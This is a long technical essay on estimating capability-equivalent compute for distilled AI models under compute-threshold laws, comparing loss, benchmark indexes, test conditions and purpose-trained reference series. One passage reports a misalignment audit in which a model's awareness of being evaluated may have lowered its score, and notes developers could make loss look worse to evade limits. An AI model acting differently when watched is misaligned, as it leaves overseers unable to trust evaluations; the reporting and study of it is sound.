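Loss changes smoothly with compute and separates even models too weak to answer exam questions. It never reaches a maximum score, but it becomes less informative near the irreducible loss. Suppose that ten times as much compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by a third. When that part is 0.30 nats, a measurement error of 0.01 nats changes the estimated compute by about 20 percent. When it is 0.05 nats, the same error changes the estimate by roughly a factor of three.

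Two developers can compare losses only if they use the same text and correct for differences between their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that models of identical capacity can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ in size. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another's cuts it into 200. If both models give the whole passage the same probability, with a total loss of 500 nats, the first model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and the second 2.5. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.5 nats per byte for both.

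If loss is the performance measure, a distilled student's C_eq depends on when the student learned from the teacher. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training will usually have a lower loss than a from-scratch model of the same size, and C_eq will reflect that. But many students go through ordinary pre-training first and then learn from the teacher's written solutions. Developers usually measure the loss of the base model (the model after pre-training), which misses everything these students learned from the teacher.

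### A single benchmark

Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, random guessing would score 25 percent, and about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, not far above the floor. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2. The score rose by 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but by only 3.8 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, so a student at 90 percent could match models that used very different amounts of compute.

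The score can rise abruptly between floor and ceiling. If a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right, a model that is right 50 percent of the time at each step solves about 0.1 percent of the tasks. At 80 percent per step it solves 11 percent, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent. A regulator could estimate C_eq fairly precisely from the steep part of such a curve, but would get almost no information from the flat part.

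A single benchmark is attractive mainly because outsiders can repeat the test cheaply. For a distilled student, though, it measures only whether the teacher passed on the one skill being tested.

### An index built from many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks to compare around 200 models, including models that have never taken the same test. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method treats each benchmark as one question in an exam, borrowing from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who answered different questions.

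Every model has an ability θ. Every benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise once models approach that difficulty. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the gap between ability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

When a model's ability θ equals a benchmark's difficulty d, its expected score is 50 percent. The fitting procedure searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce a table of published scores, in which many entries are missing. Since the formula depends only on θ − d, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the expected scores. Epoch AI therefore fixes its public scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

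Take an easy benchmark with d = 130 and a hard one with d = 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A student that scores 73 percent on the easy one has an ability of

θ = 130 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 0.1 ≈ 140

and should score about 27 percent on the hard one. Another model took only the hard benchmark and scored 50 percent, so its ability is 150. The index can now place it 10 points above the student, although the two share no test result. Models with abilities of 170 and 180 would score 98 and 99 percent on the easy benchmark, which hardly separates them, but 88 and 95 percent on the hard one. An index keeps working for as long as people keep adding harder benchmarks to it.

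The ECI score also rises less smoothly with compute than loss does. Meta trained the four Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. In the scores that accompany Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the versions with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters have ECI scores of 94.5, 103.4, 102.9 and 113.6. The 34-billion version scores slightly below the 13-billion version, which used well under half as much compute. The interval for the 34-billion version's score runs from 80 to 110, so the difference may be just noise.

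In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian method, which starts from a stated range of plausible abilities, difficulties and slopes and narrows it as scores come in. Each model then has a distribution of possible abilities, which stays wide if the model has few test results. Scores from before the revision illustrate how wide the uncertainty can be. Google's Gemma 3 27B, a distilled student, scored 130.7, just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its interval ran from 120.1, level with Claude 3 Sonnet, to 133.3, above Gemini 1.5 Pro. The interval for o3, an OpenAI model nearer the frontier of its day, was only 5 points wide. The students that matter for thresholds are often small, open models like Gemma, so a regulator should not assume their intervals will be as narrow as o3's.

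Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies capability, and that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks without improving them overall. Index points also have no natural equivalent in FLOP, so C_eq needs a further conversion from ability to compute.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether loss or an index is the better measure of a model. They were debating when to slow down AI development, but the figures they published are directly relevant to C_eq.

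*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared metric for comparing developers' models and setting safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a similar appeal eight days later. Loss has advantages for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before the later and possibly riskier stages of training begin.

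Pachocki also released OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, analyses the data, which cover 13 models tested on held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

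Outsiders cannot repeat a measurement on OpenAI's private code, and OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) also relays a concern that the figures may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Uncorrected figures would therefore understate how much GPT-4o improved on GPT-4.

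Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss curve in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important for C_eq is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts.

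Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason in writing before it answers. A model may be bad at predicting "1776" right after "37 × 48 =". After reasoning training, it may first write that 37 × 40 is 1,480 and 37 × 8 is 296, then add them and get the answer right. But held-out text often gives the result without the working, so the model's loss on that text may not improve at all. Pachocki also notes in the post that this written working, called chain-of-thought reasoning, does not reduce perplexity.

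The figures in the table come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so their loss figures are comparable only within each company.

| Model | Developer | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
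| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. C_eq based on loss would also rank the two models wrongly, giving GPT-4.5 a higher figure than o3.

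Anthropic is a party to the argument and built the index it used. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the internal version relies mostly on Anthropic's own benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. But Epoch AI's public scores support the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 and o3 scores 146.8, and their intervals do not overlap. The losses barely differ because, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, so measuring the base model could hardly have distinguished them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

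Loss is still useful. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for differences in tokenizers. Together, these accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, however, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Two students with the same loss but released a year apart would therefore get the same C_eq, even though the newer one was clearly stronger. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which partly addresses the concern about OpenAI's data. It is not known whether the result holds for closed frontier models.

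Kaplan's other two objections concern how developers would respond to a limit based on loss. They could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not pay for low loss. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller base models, and this could be more dangerous. Kaplan offers some preliminary evidence from an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, which may have lowered its score.

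Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of the finished model's capabilities, targeted internal tests, and a measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. A similar approach seems right for C_eq. Loss can help check an estimate when the student's teacher contributed during pre-training, but the main measure has to cover the finished model.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. This matters more for compute thresholds than the argument about loss, because these models would fall below the thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Such thresholds therefore miss other capable models besides those distilled from stronger ones.

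### One student, several equivalents

An index gives a student model a single score for ability, but teachers do not improve every skill equally. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemma team, lists scores for a student with 4 billion parameters and for three previous-generation models. The tests cover competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

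The last column gives the student's capability-equivalent compute, estimated from each test alone. The estimates use 6 × N × D for the older models' compute and place the student between its neighbours on a logarithmic compute scale, in proportion to its score.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Student: Gemma 3 4B | Implied equivalent (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 27.2 | 49.4 | 55.6 | 75.6 | Above 2.1 × 10^24 |
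| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 30.8 | 8 × 10^23 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.2 | 10.8 | 20.4 | 12.6 | 6 × 10^23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.6 | 46.8 | 56.9 | 43.6 | 3 × 10^23 |
| SimpleQA | 2.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 1 × 10^23 |

The student's own training run took about 1 × 10^23 FLOP, so its equivalence ratio is about 1 for factual recall and more than 20 for mathematics. These estimates are rough. The lower four figures are probably too low, because the two smaller Gemma 2 models were themselves distilled, and a series trained from scratch would probably have needed more compute to reach the same scores. The spread between tests would probably remain, because a worked solution teaches a method that a student can reuse on many problems, while a small model can store only a limited number of separate facts.

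A regulator could average these figures, take the highest one or keep them apart.

An average is the easiest to defend as a measure of general ability, but the result depends on which mean the regulator uses. If mathematics is counted at its minimum of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the arithmetic mean of the five figures is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the geometric mean is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The result also depends on which tests are in the set. Adding three more mathematics benchmarks would raise the student's average even though the model had not changed.

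An index also averages across skills, though less visibly. Suppose a student model scores 88 percent on a mathematics benchmark with difficulty 130 and 12 percent on a recall benchmark with difficulty 140, both with a slope of 0.1. Taken separately, the scores correspond to abilities of 150 and 120. A single ability fitted to both by least squares is 135, which describes neither skill well, since a model with that ability would be expected to score 62 and 38 percent.

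Taking the maximum across tests keeps an ordinary weakness from hiding a dangerous strength. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and this bias grows as a regulator runs more tests. A maximum rule would also bring in models for abilities that lawmakers weren't worried about. The Gemma student's classification, for example, would depend on contest mathematics.

A separate figure for each hazardous domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, fits the purpose of these laws better. A model would come under the rule if its C_eq in any listed domain exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows that a single-domain index is feasible by combining results on individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks. A cybersecurity index would need many questions of varied difficulty, and the reference models' results on all of them.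 That would be expensive, and the regulator would probably have to keep the most dangerous questions secret, which would make the result harder for outsiders to check. Separate domain figures still seem the best basis for a rule, with a general index alongside them for dangers that nobody has thought to test.

### Test conditions

The same model can get very different scores depending on how the tester runs it. Epoch AI therefore labels many of its public scores with a reasoning setting, such as "high" for o3 or 64,000 tokens of thinking for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AECI comparison was uneven because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup but OpenAI's models in their public setup.

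Reasoning budget has a large effect on scores. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, allowing 100 times as much computation per answer can raise a reasoning model's score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. Tools also affect scores. A model that can run code does not have to multiply large numbers itself, and one with a search engine does not need to remember facts, so SimpleQA would become a test of searching.

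The number of attempts can matter just as much. A model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Whether that counts as success depends on the use. One success in ten may be enough for someone trying to break into a computer system, because they can see which attempt worked. Someone with a medical question usually cannot tell which of ten answers is right, so a single attempt or a majority vote is the fairer test for that use.

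Even when every model is tested under the same conditions, the choice of conditions affects C_eq, because some models benefit more than others from extra attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that a 7-billion-parameter student of its R1 model scored 55.5 percent on AIME with a single attempt and 83.3 percent when the testers took the most common of 64 answers. R1 itself scored 79.8 percent with a single attempt. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent with the same voting. If the reference models resemble GPT-4o, increasing the number of attempts will raise the student's C_eq.

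A rule therefore has to fix these conditions for both the distilled model and the reference model, and specify whether the reference recipe includes reasoning training. For a hazardous domain, the sensible choice is the setup that a determined user could afford, even if most customers don't use the model that way.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Some models do well on a test because their developers prepared them for that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, which is training on the actual test questions. Training on many similar multiple-choice questions is legitimate, but the resulting score will overstate the model's general advantage over a model without that practice.

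"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares the performance of more than 50 base models for a given amount of training compute. Models from after November 2023 were ahead of older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After every model, old and new, was fine-tuned on the same practice material for each benchmark, the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared. This suggests that much of their apparent improvement in using compute came from better preparation for the tests.

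A 7-point gap on MMLU is nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so the effect on C_eq could be very large. Distilled students are especially prone to this effect because a teacher's outputs often consist of questions with worked answers, the same format as the test. This may explain much of the Gemma student's lead in mathematics. Preparing models equally for the test also helps with the reference curve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that as models trained more on the task, abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale appeared at smaller scales and more gradually.

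*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) extends the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without fine-tuning, different benchmarks often ranked the models in conflicting orders. Giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark made the rankings agree much better with each other, and better with rankings by perplexity. If that holds for distilled students, the choice of measure would matter less than the Gemma scores suggest. But two tests can rank models in the same order and still imply very different amounts of compute.

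Equal preparation requires the tester to fine-tune the model, which the developer of a closed student would have to allow. The practice material can also contain text written by other models. For GSM8K, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two collections of mathematics problems whose makers had generated much of the content with OpenAI models. A reference model trained on such data is learning from a teacher and no longer counts as trained from scratch. A regulator would need practice questions written by people, or at least a limit on how much model-written material the reference models may train on.

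It is also debatable whether a rule about danger should remove the effect of preparation at all. If a developer has trained a student specifically to find software vulnerabilities, an attacker gets that trained model, so its unadjusted score is the relevant one. Testing models after equal preparation measures what they could do with further training. That is highly relevant for a model with downloadable weights, which anyone can fine-tune, but much less so for one available only through the developer's own service. For open models, a regulator could reasonably calculate C_eq with and without equal preparation and use the higher figure.

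## Estimating equivalent compute from a purpose-trained series of models

The most controlled way to estimate C_eq is to train comparison models for this purpose. A regulator, or a laboratory working for it, trains a series of small models with the reference recipe, fits a curve to their losses and uses it to estimate how much compute the recipe would need to reach the student's loss. Every model in this reference series follows the same recipe, so their losses differ only because of size, data and chance.

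AI companies already make this calculation when they decide whether to change their own training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did it for Beam, its first model with downloadable weights. Engineers trained models of increasing size with the current recipe and fitted a curve of loss against compute. They then trained models with a proposed change and calculated

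compute efficiency = compute the current recipe would need for the same loss / compute used

If a changed model uses 10^21 FLOP to reach a loss for which the current recipe would need 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, its compute efficiency is 1.2. This is an equivalence ratio, with loss as the measure and the company's current recipe as the reference. Reflection AI disregarded differences of less than 5 percent because chance alone could produce them. An estimate for a distilled student will usually be much rougher, because the student may be far stronger than any model in the series, which would require extrapolating the curve well beyond its data.

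### Training the series

The regulator first fixes the architecture, the tokenizer, the mixture of text and the training algorithm. It also needs rules for setting the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the parameters) and the batch size (how much text each step uses) as models grow. If the smallest models are badly tuned and the larger ones are not, the curve looks too steep and a strong student's C_eq comes out too low. *ArchSpace* (2026) provides reference series for two current designs, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, and addresses this problem by trying several learning rates and batch sizes for each model size at each of five compute budgets. Larger runs then test whether the fitted curve extrapolates.

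The regulator also has to decide how much text each model should be trained on. A common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 language model whose developers had trained more than 400 smaller models to find the best way to divide compute between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) counted those models' parameters in three ways and got about 20 each time. But the best ratio depends on the training recipe, and better text seems to lower it.

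A regulator that already knew the best ratio of data to model size could train every model at that ratio and fit loss directly to compute. Reflection AI also kept the ratio constant within each experiment. If the best ratio is unknown, the series has to vary size and data separately, because the fit cannot separate their effects on loss if they rise together. This can badly distort the estimates. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), a series on Wikipedia text in which size and data rose together gave a model-size coefficient of 4.26 million, while a series that varied them separately gave 239.

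Small models also need too little text to have to repeat any, whereas a large training run may have to repeat some of its data. Beam's training made an average of 1.73 passes over its text and 2.32 over its code. Reflection AI therefore gave each small model a proportionally smaller stock of text, so that it repeated each source about as often as the final model would. Without this step, the curve from a reference series overstates how well large models can perform, because it is based on models that never ran short of fresh text.

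### Fitting the curve and inverting it

The usual formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term with A is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the term with B is the extra loss from training on too little text. A computer finds the five constants by starting from many guesses, adjusting each one until the formula matches the measured losses as closely as it can, and keeping the best result. The standard procedure in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) uses a grid of 4,500 starting points.

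Care at this stage matters, because the Chinchilla developers' own published fit was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the original runs from the positions and colours of dots in a figure, set aside five outliers and repeated the fit. The original software had stopped before it found the best constants, and the published version had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the developers had trained Chinchilla itself with 20. The corrected fit agrees with 20:

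E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658

These constants describe an old training recipe, so a regulator should not use them for a model released in 2026. They are useful for showing the method because they are public and other researchers have checked them.

A developer with a fixed compute budget C = 6ND can afford more parameters only by training on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest at the point where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when

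αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives the best size and the best amount of data:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula makes both extra terms fall at the same rate as compute grows, so they merge into one:

L_best(C) = E + K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

With the corrected constants, γ is 0.178 and K is about 2,708. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) obtains the same exponent from the same data. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the reducible part of the loss by about a third. This is the reference curve, and solving it for C gives the estimate:

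C_eq = (K / (L − E))^(1/γ)

L is the student's loss, measured on the same text as the reference models' losses. The exponent 1/γ is about 5.6, so halving the reducible loss takes roughly 49 times as much compute, and small errors in L or E cause large errors in C_eq. The equation has no solution if L is at or below E.

The formula is convenient, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also finds that a small neural network predicts the Chinchilla losses better. A more serious test comes from Delphi, an open series of models trained with a single recipe by the Marin Community, a group of researchers who work in public. Of its 88 runs, 81 used between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the formula to those 81 and predicted the losses of the other seven, which used up to 10^23 FLOP, with an average error of 0.149 nats. The Marin team's own forecast was off by only 0.018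 nats.

Delphi's design suggests a more direct way to build the curve, since the team trained models of several sizes at each of a set of fixed compute budgets. At any one budget, a model that is too small or too large has a higher loss than one in between. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes the usual procedure of fitting a parabola to the losses at each budget and taking its lowest point as the best model for that budget. A curve through the lowest points then relates compute to the best loss, without modeling every badly proportioned run. The parabola is an approximation, and according to the same paper, it introduces systematic errors.

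The Marin team registered a forecast of its largest run's final loss in advance. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss for a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 FLOP. That run was over 300 times larger than any run in the fit. Few published tests are as encouraging for C_eq. However, such tests show only that a careful team can extrapolate its own recipe, and 10^23 FLOP is a hundredth of the EU threshold.

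### A model with 8 billion parameters

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its training took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If its developer trained it from scratch with the Chinchilla recipe, the formula predicts a loss of

1.8172 + 0.1733 + 0.0316 = 2.022 nats per token

The middle figure is the loss from limited size and the last is the loss from limited data. The reducible part is 0.2049, so

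C_eq = (2,708 / 0.2049)^5.6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The model's training compute was more than five times its C_eq. A compute-optimal model with about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The small model was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, almost a hundred times the optimal ratio, and by the end of training more text was reducing its loss very little. Even if unlimited text reduced the data term to zero, the loss would be 1.990 and C_eq would be about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the compute used in the original run.

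The exact figures may be inaccurate, because the Chinchilla runs used at most 500 billion tokens and this model used thirty times as many. The direction of the result does not depend on them, because for any recipe that follows the formula, a run that departs from the best ratio of model size to data has a C_eq below its actual compute.

Such runs are common. A small model costs less to run for each customer, so developers are willing to spend more on its training than is optimal under the formula. Beam and the Gemma student with 4 billion parameters both have about 1,000 training tokens per active parameter.

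| Model trained from scratch | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | C_eq (FLOP) | Equivalence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion parameters, 640 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.022 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.022 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.18 |
| 100 billion parameters, 33 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.913 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 0.47 |

The model in the last row has no teacher and uses twice the compute of the EU threshold, yet its C_eq is just below 10^25. A law that replaced training compute with C_eq would release it from duties it has today. Lawmakers who want an equivalence test to close a gap, and not to open another, should therefore compare the threshold with the larger of the two figures:

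regulated compute = max(C_student, C_eq)

A developer could object that this is one-sided, since a model that performs like one trained with 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP should not have the duties of a larger one. The objection has some force, and developers can already raise it through the EU's rebuttal procedure. But a low C_eq based on loss is weak evidence that the finished model is harmless, because loss does not capture most of what a model learns after pre-training.

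Without its teacher's contribution, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have an equivalence ratio of 0.18, so the teacher would have to raise C_eq more than fivefold to bring the ratio to 1. To find out what the teacher contributed, one should compare the student's ratio with that of a from-scratch model of the same size and data, not with 1.

The very high ratios that worry regulators may be unattainable when C_eq is measured on loss. The hypothetical student from the beginning, with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, had a C_eq of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP on a broad set of tests. To have the same C_eq on loss under the Chinchilla recipe, it would need a reducible loss of 0.085, but its limited size alone contributes 0.126, however much text it trains on. Its teacher would have to lower its loss further than unlimited text could, and scaling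 laws of distillation are needed to determine whether teachers can do that.

### From loss to benchmark accuracy

A rule based on test scores needs a curve of accuracy against compute. Fitting one directly is difficult because small models score no better than chance on many tests. The usual solution has two steps. The researcher predicts a loss from size and data, then converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

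accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as the loss falls. The loss is normally task-specific and based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. It can fall long before the model starts getting answers right. For example, if the probability of the correct answer rises from 1 to 10 percent while a wrong answer stays at 40 percent, the loss falls a lot but accuracy does not change.

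To find C_eq, the regulator converts the student's score into a task loss, then finds the compute at which the reference models reach that loss. For example, on an invented four-choice test with a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 90 percent, L₀ = 0.80 and k = 10, a student that scores 75 percent matches a reference model with a task loss of 0.80 − ln(50/15)/10, or about 0.68. If the recipe's irreducible loss on this task is 0.40, and the reducible part is 0.28 at 10^23 FLOP and falls with compute at the same rate as in the Chinchilla fit, the student's C_eq is about 10^23 FLOP.

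The calculation uses the student's test score but not its loss, so only the reference models have to follow the S-curve. This is an advantage with distilled models, since a student trained on worked solutions may score much higher than a from-scratch model with the same loss.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known version of the two-step method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a reference series, or "ladder", of 16 models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two much larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1 percent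 of the compute used to train the two target models.

On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions for both targets were within 2 percentage points. On four others the error averaged about 7 points, and scores on the harder-to-predict tests tended to fluctuate more during training. An error that is acceptable when forecasting accuracy can be large when estimating compute. In the invented example above, a score 2 points higher would raise C_eq by almost half, and one 7 points higher would raise it about sixfold.

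Bhagia and colleagues also found that compute alone is not enough to predict the scores of models trained far past the best ratio of data to model size, because two such models can use the same number of operations and still score differently. The first step therefore has to treat model size and amount of data as separate inputs. C_eq avoids part of this problem by comparing the student only with well-proportioned reference models, but the regulator still needs both variables to identify those models.

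The S-curve is an assumption that often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task scores, after a suitable transformation, closely followed the expected straight-line trend in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the method for assuming that average loss contains everything needed to predict a score, and for having too few parameters to describe how scores behave.

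A regulator can reduce this problem by fitting a separate curve for each benchmark, as Meta did for Llama 3, and dropping benchmarks where the reference models do not follow a curve. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) follows Meta's method and adds error bands by refitting the curve to random samples of the fitted runs and measuring how much the predicted accuracy varies.

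### When the small models cannot do the test

The two-step method works best when the tester can score a model by the probability it gives to each listed answer. Bhagia and colleagues needed this format because their small models failed when asked to reply with an option's letter. Many of the most important tests, such as writing a working program or solving a long problem, have no list of answers.

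Delphi's small models also scored near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even while the underlying probabilities improved steadily. To relate those probabilities to scores, Marin Community fitted the S-curve to a pool of outside models. This is a sensible forecasting method, but it weakens the controlled comparison because the second half of the reference curve comes from models trained with other developers' recipes, some of which may themselves have been distilled.

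To keep the comparison within one recipe, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test easier. They gave each model part of a worked solution, either its opening words or the whole text with a share of the words blanked out. Without hints, the Delphi models barely scored on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, until they reached 10^22 FLOP. With half of the words in the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7 percent. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help had much the same effect as extra compute. A single law can therefore describe both:

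accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−(b₁ log₁₀ C + b₂H + b₃)))

H is the amount of help, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the prediction for the ordinary test, and solving for C then gives the equivalent compute without an intermediate loss curve.

The largest Delphi model, at 10^23 FLOP, scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K. A hinted law fitted to models of at most 10^20 FLOP predicted this score to within 3 points, using another kind of hint in which a stronger model influences the choice of each word. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error by only one point. Across several model families, hints cut the median error on GSM8K and two harder tests from 21 points to 4.3.

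Using a stronger model in the test does not turn the reference models into distilled ones, because it affects only their answers during the test and leaves their weights unchanged. The greater problem is that the evidence may not apply to more capable models. A model that scores 26 percent on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, is much less capable than any student model that a regulator would worry about, and such a student would score close to the maximum.

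Delphi and the ladder by Bhagia and colleagues also consist entirely of base models. If the reference recipe includes reasoning training, every model in the series needs that training too, and its compute has to count towards C. Van Adrichem and colleagues did test finished models from the Qwen and Gemma families, but measured their scale in parameters instead of compute. A full reference series with reasoning training would be a larger undertaking than any of these.

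### Who could afford a reference series

At the price used earlier, $1.78 an hour for an H100 chip running at half its top speed, a dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP. The ladder by Bhagia and colleagues would cost around $5,200. Delphi's 81 small runs together used at most 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost $24,000, and its largest run would cost $100,000.

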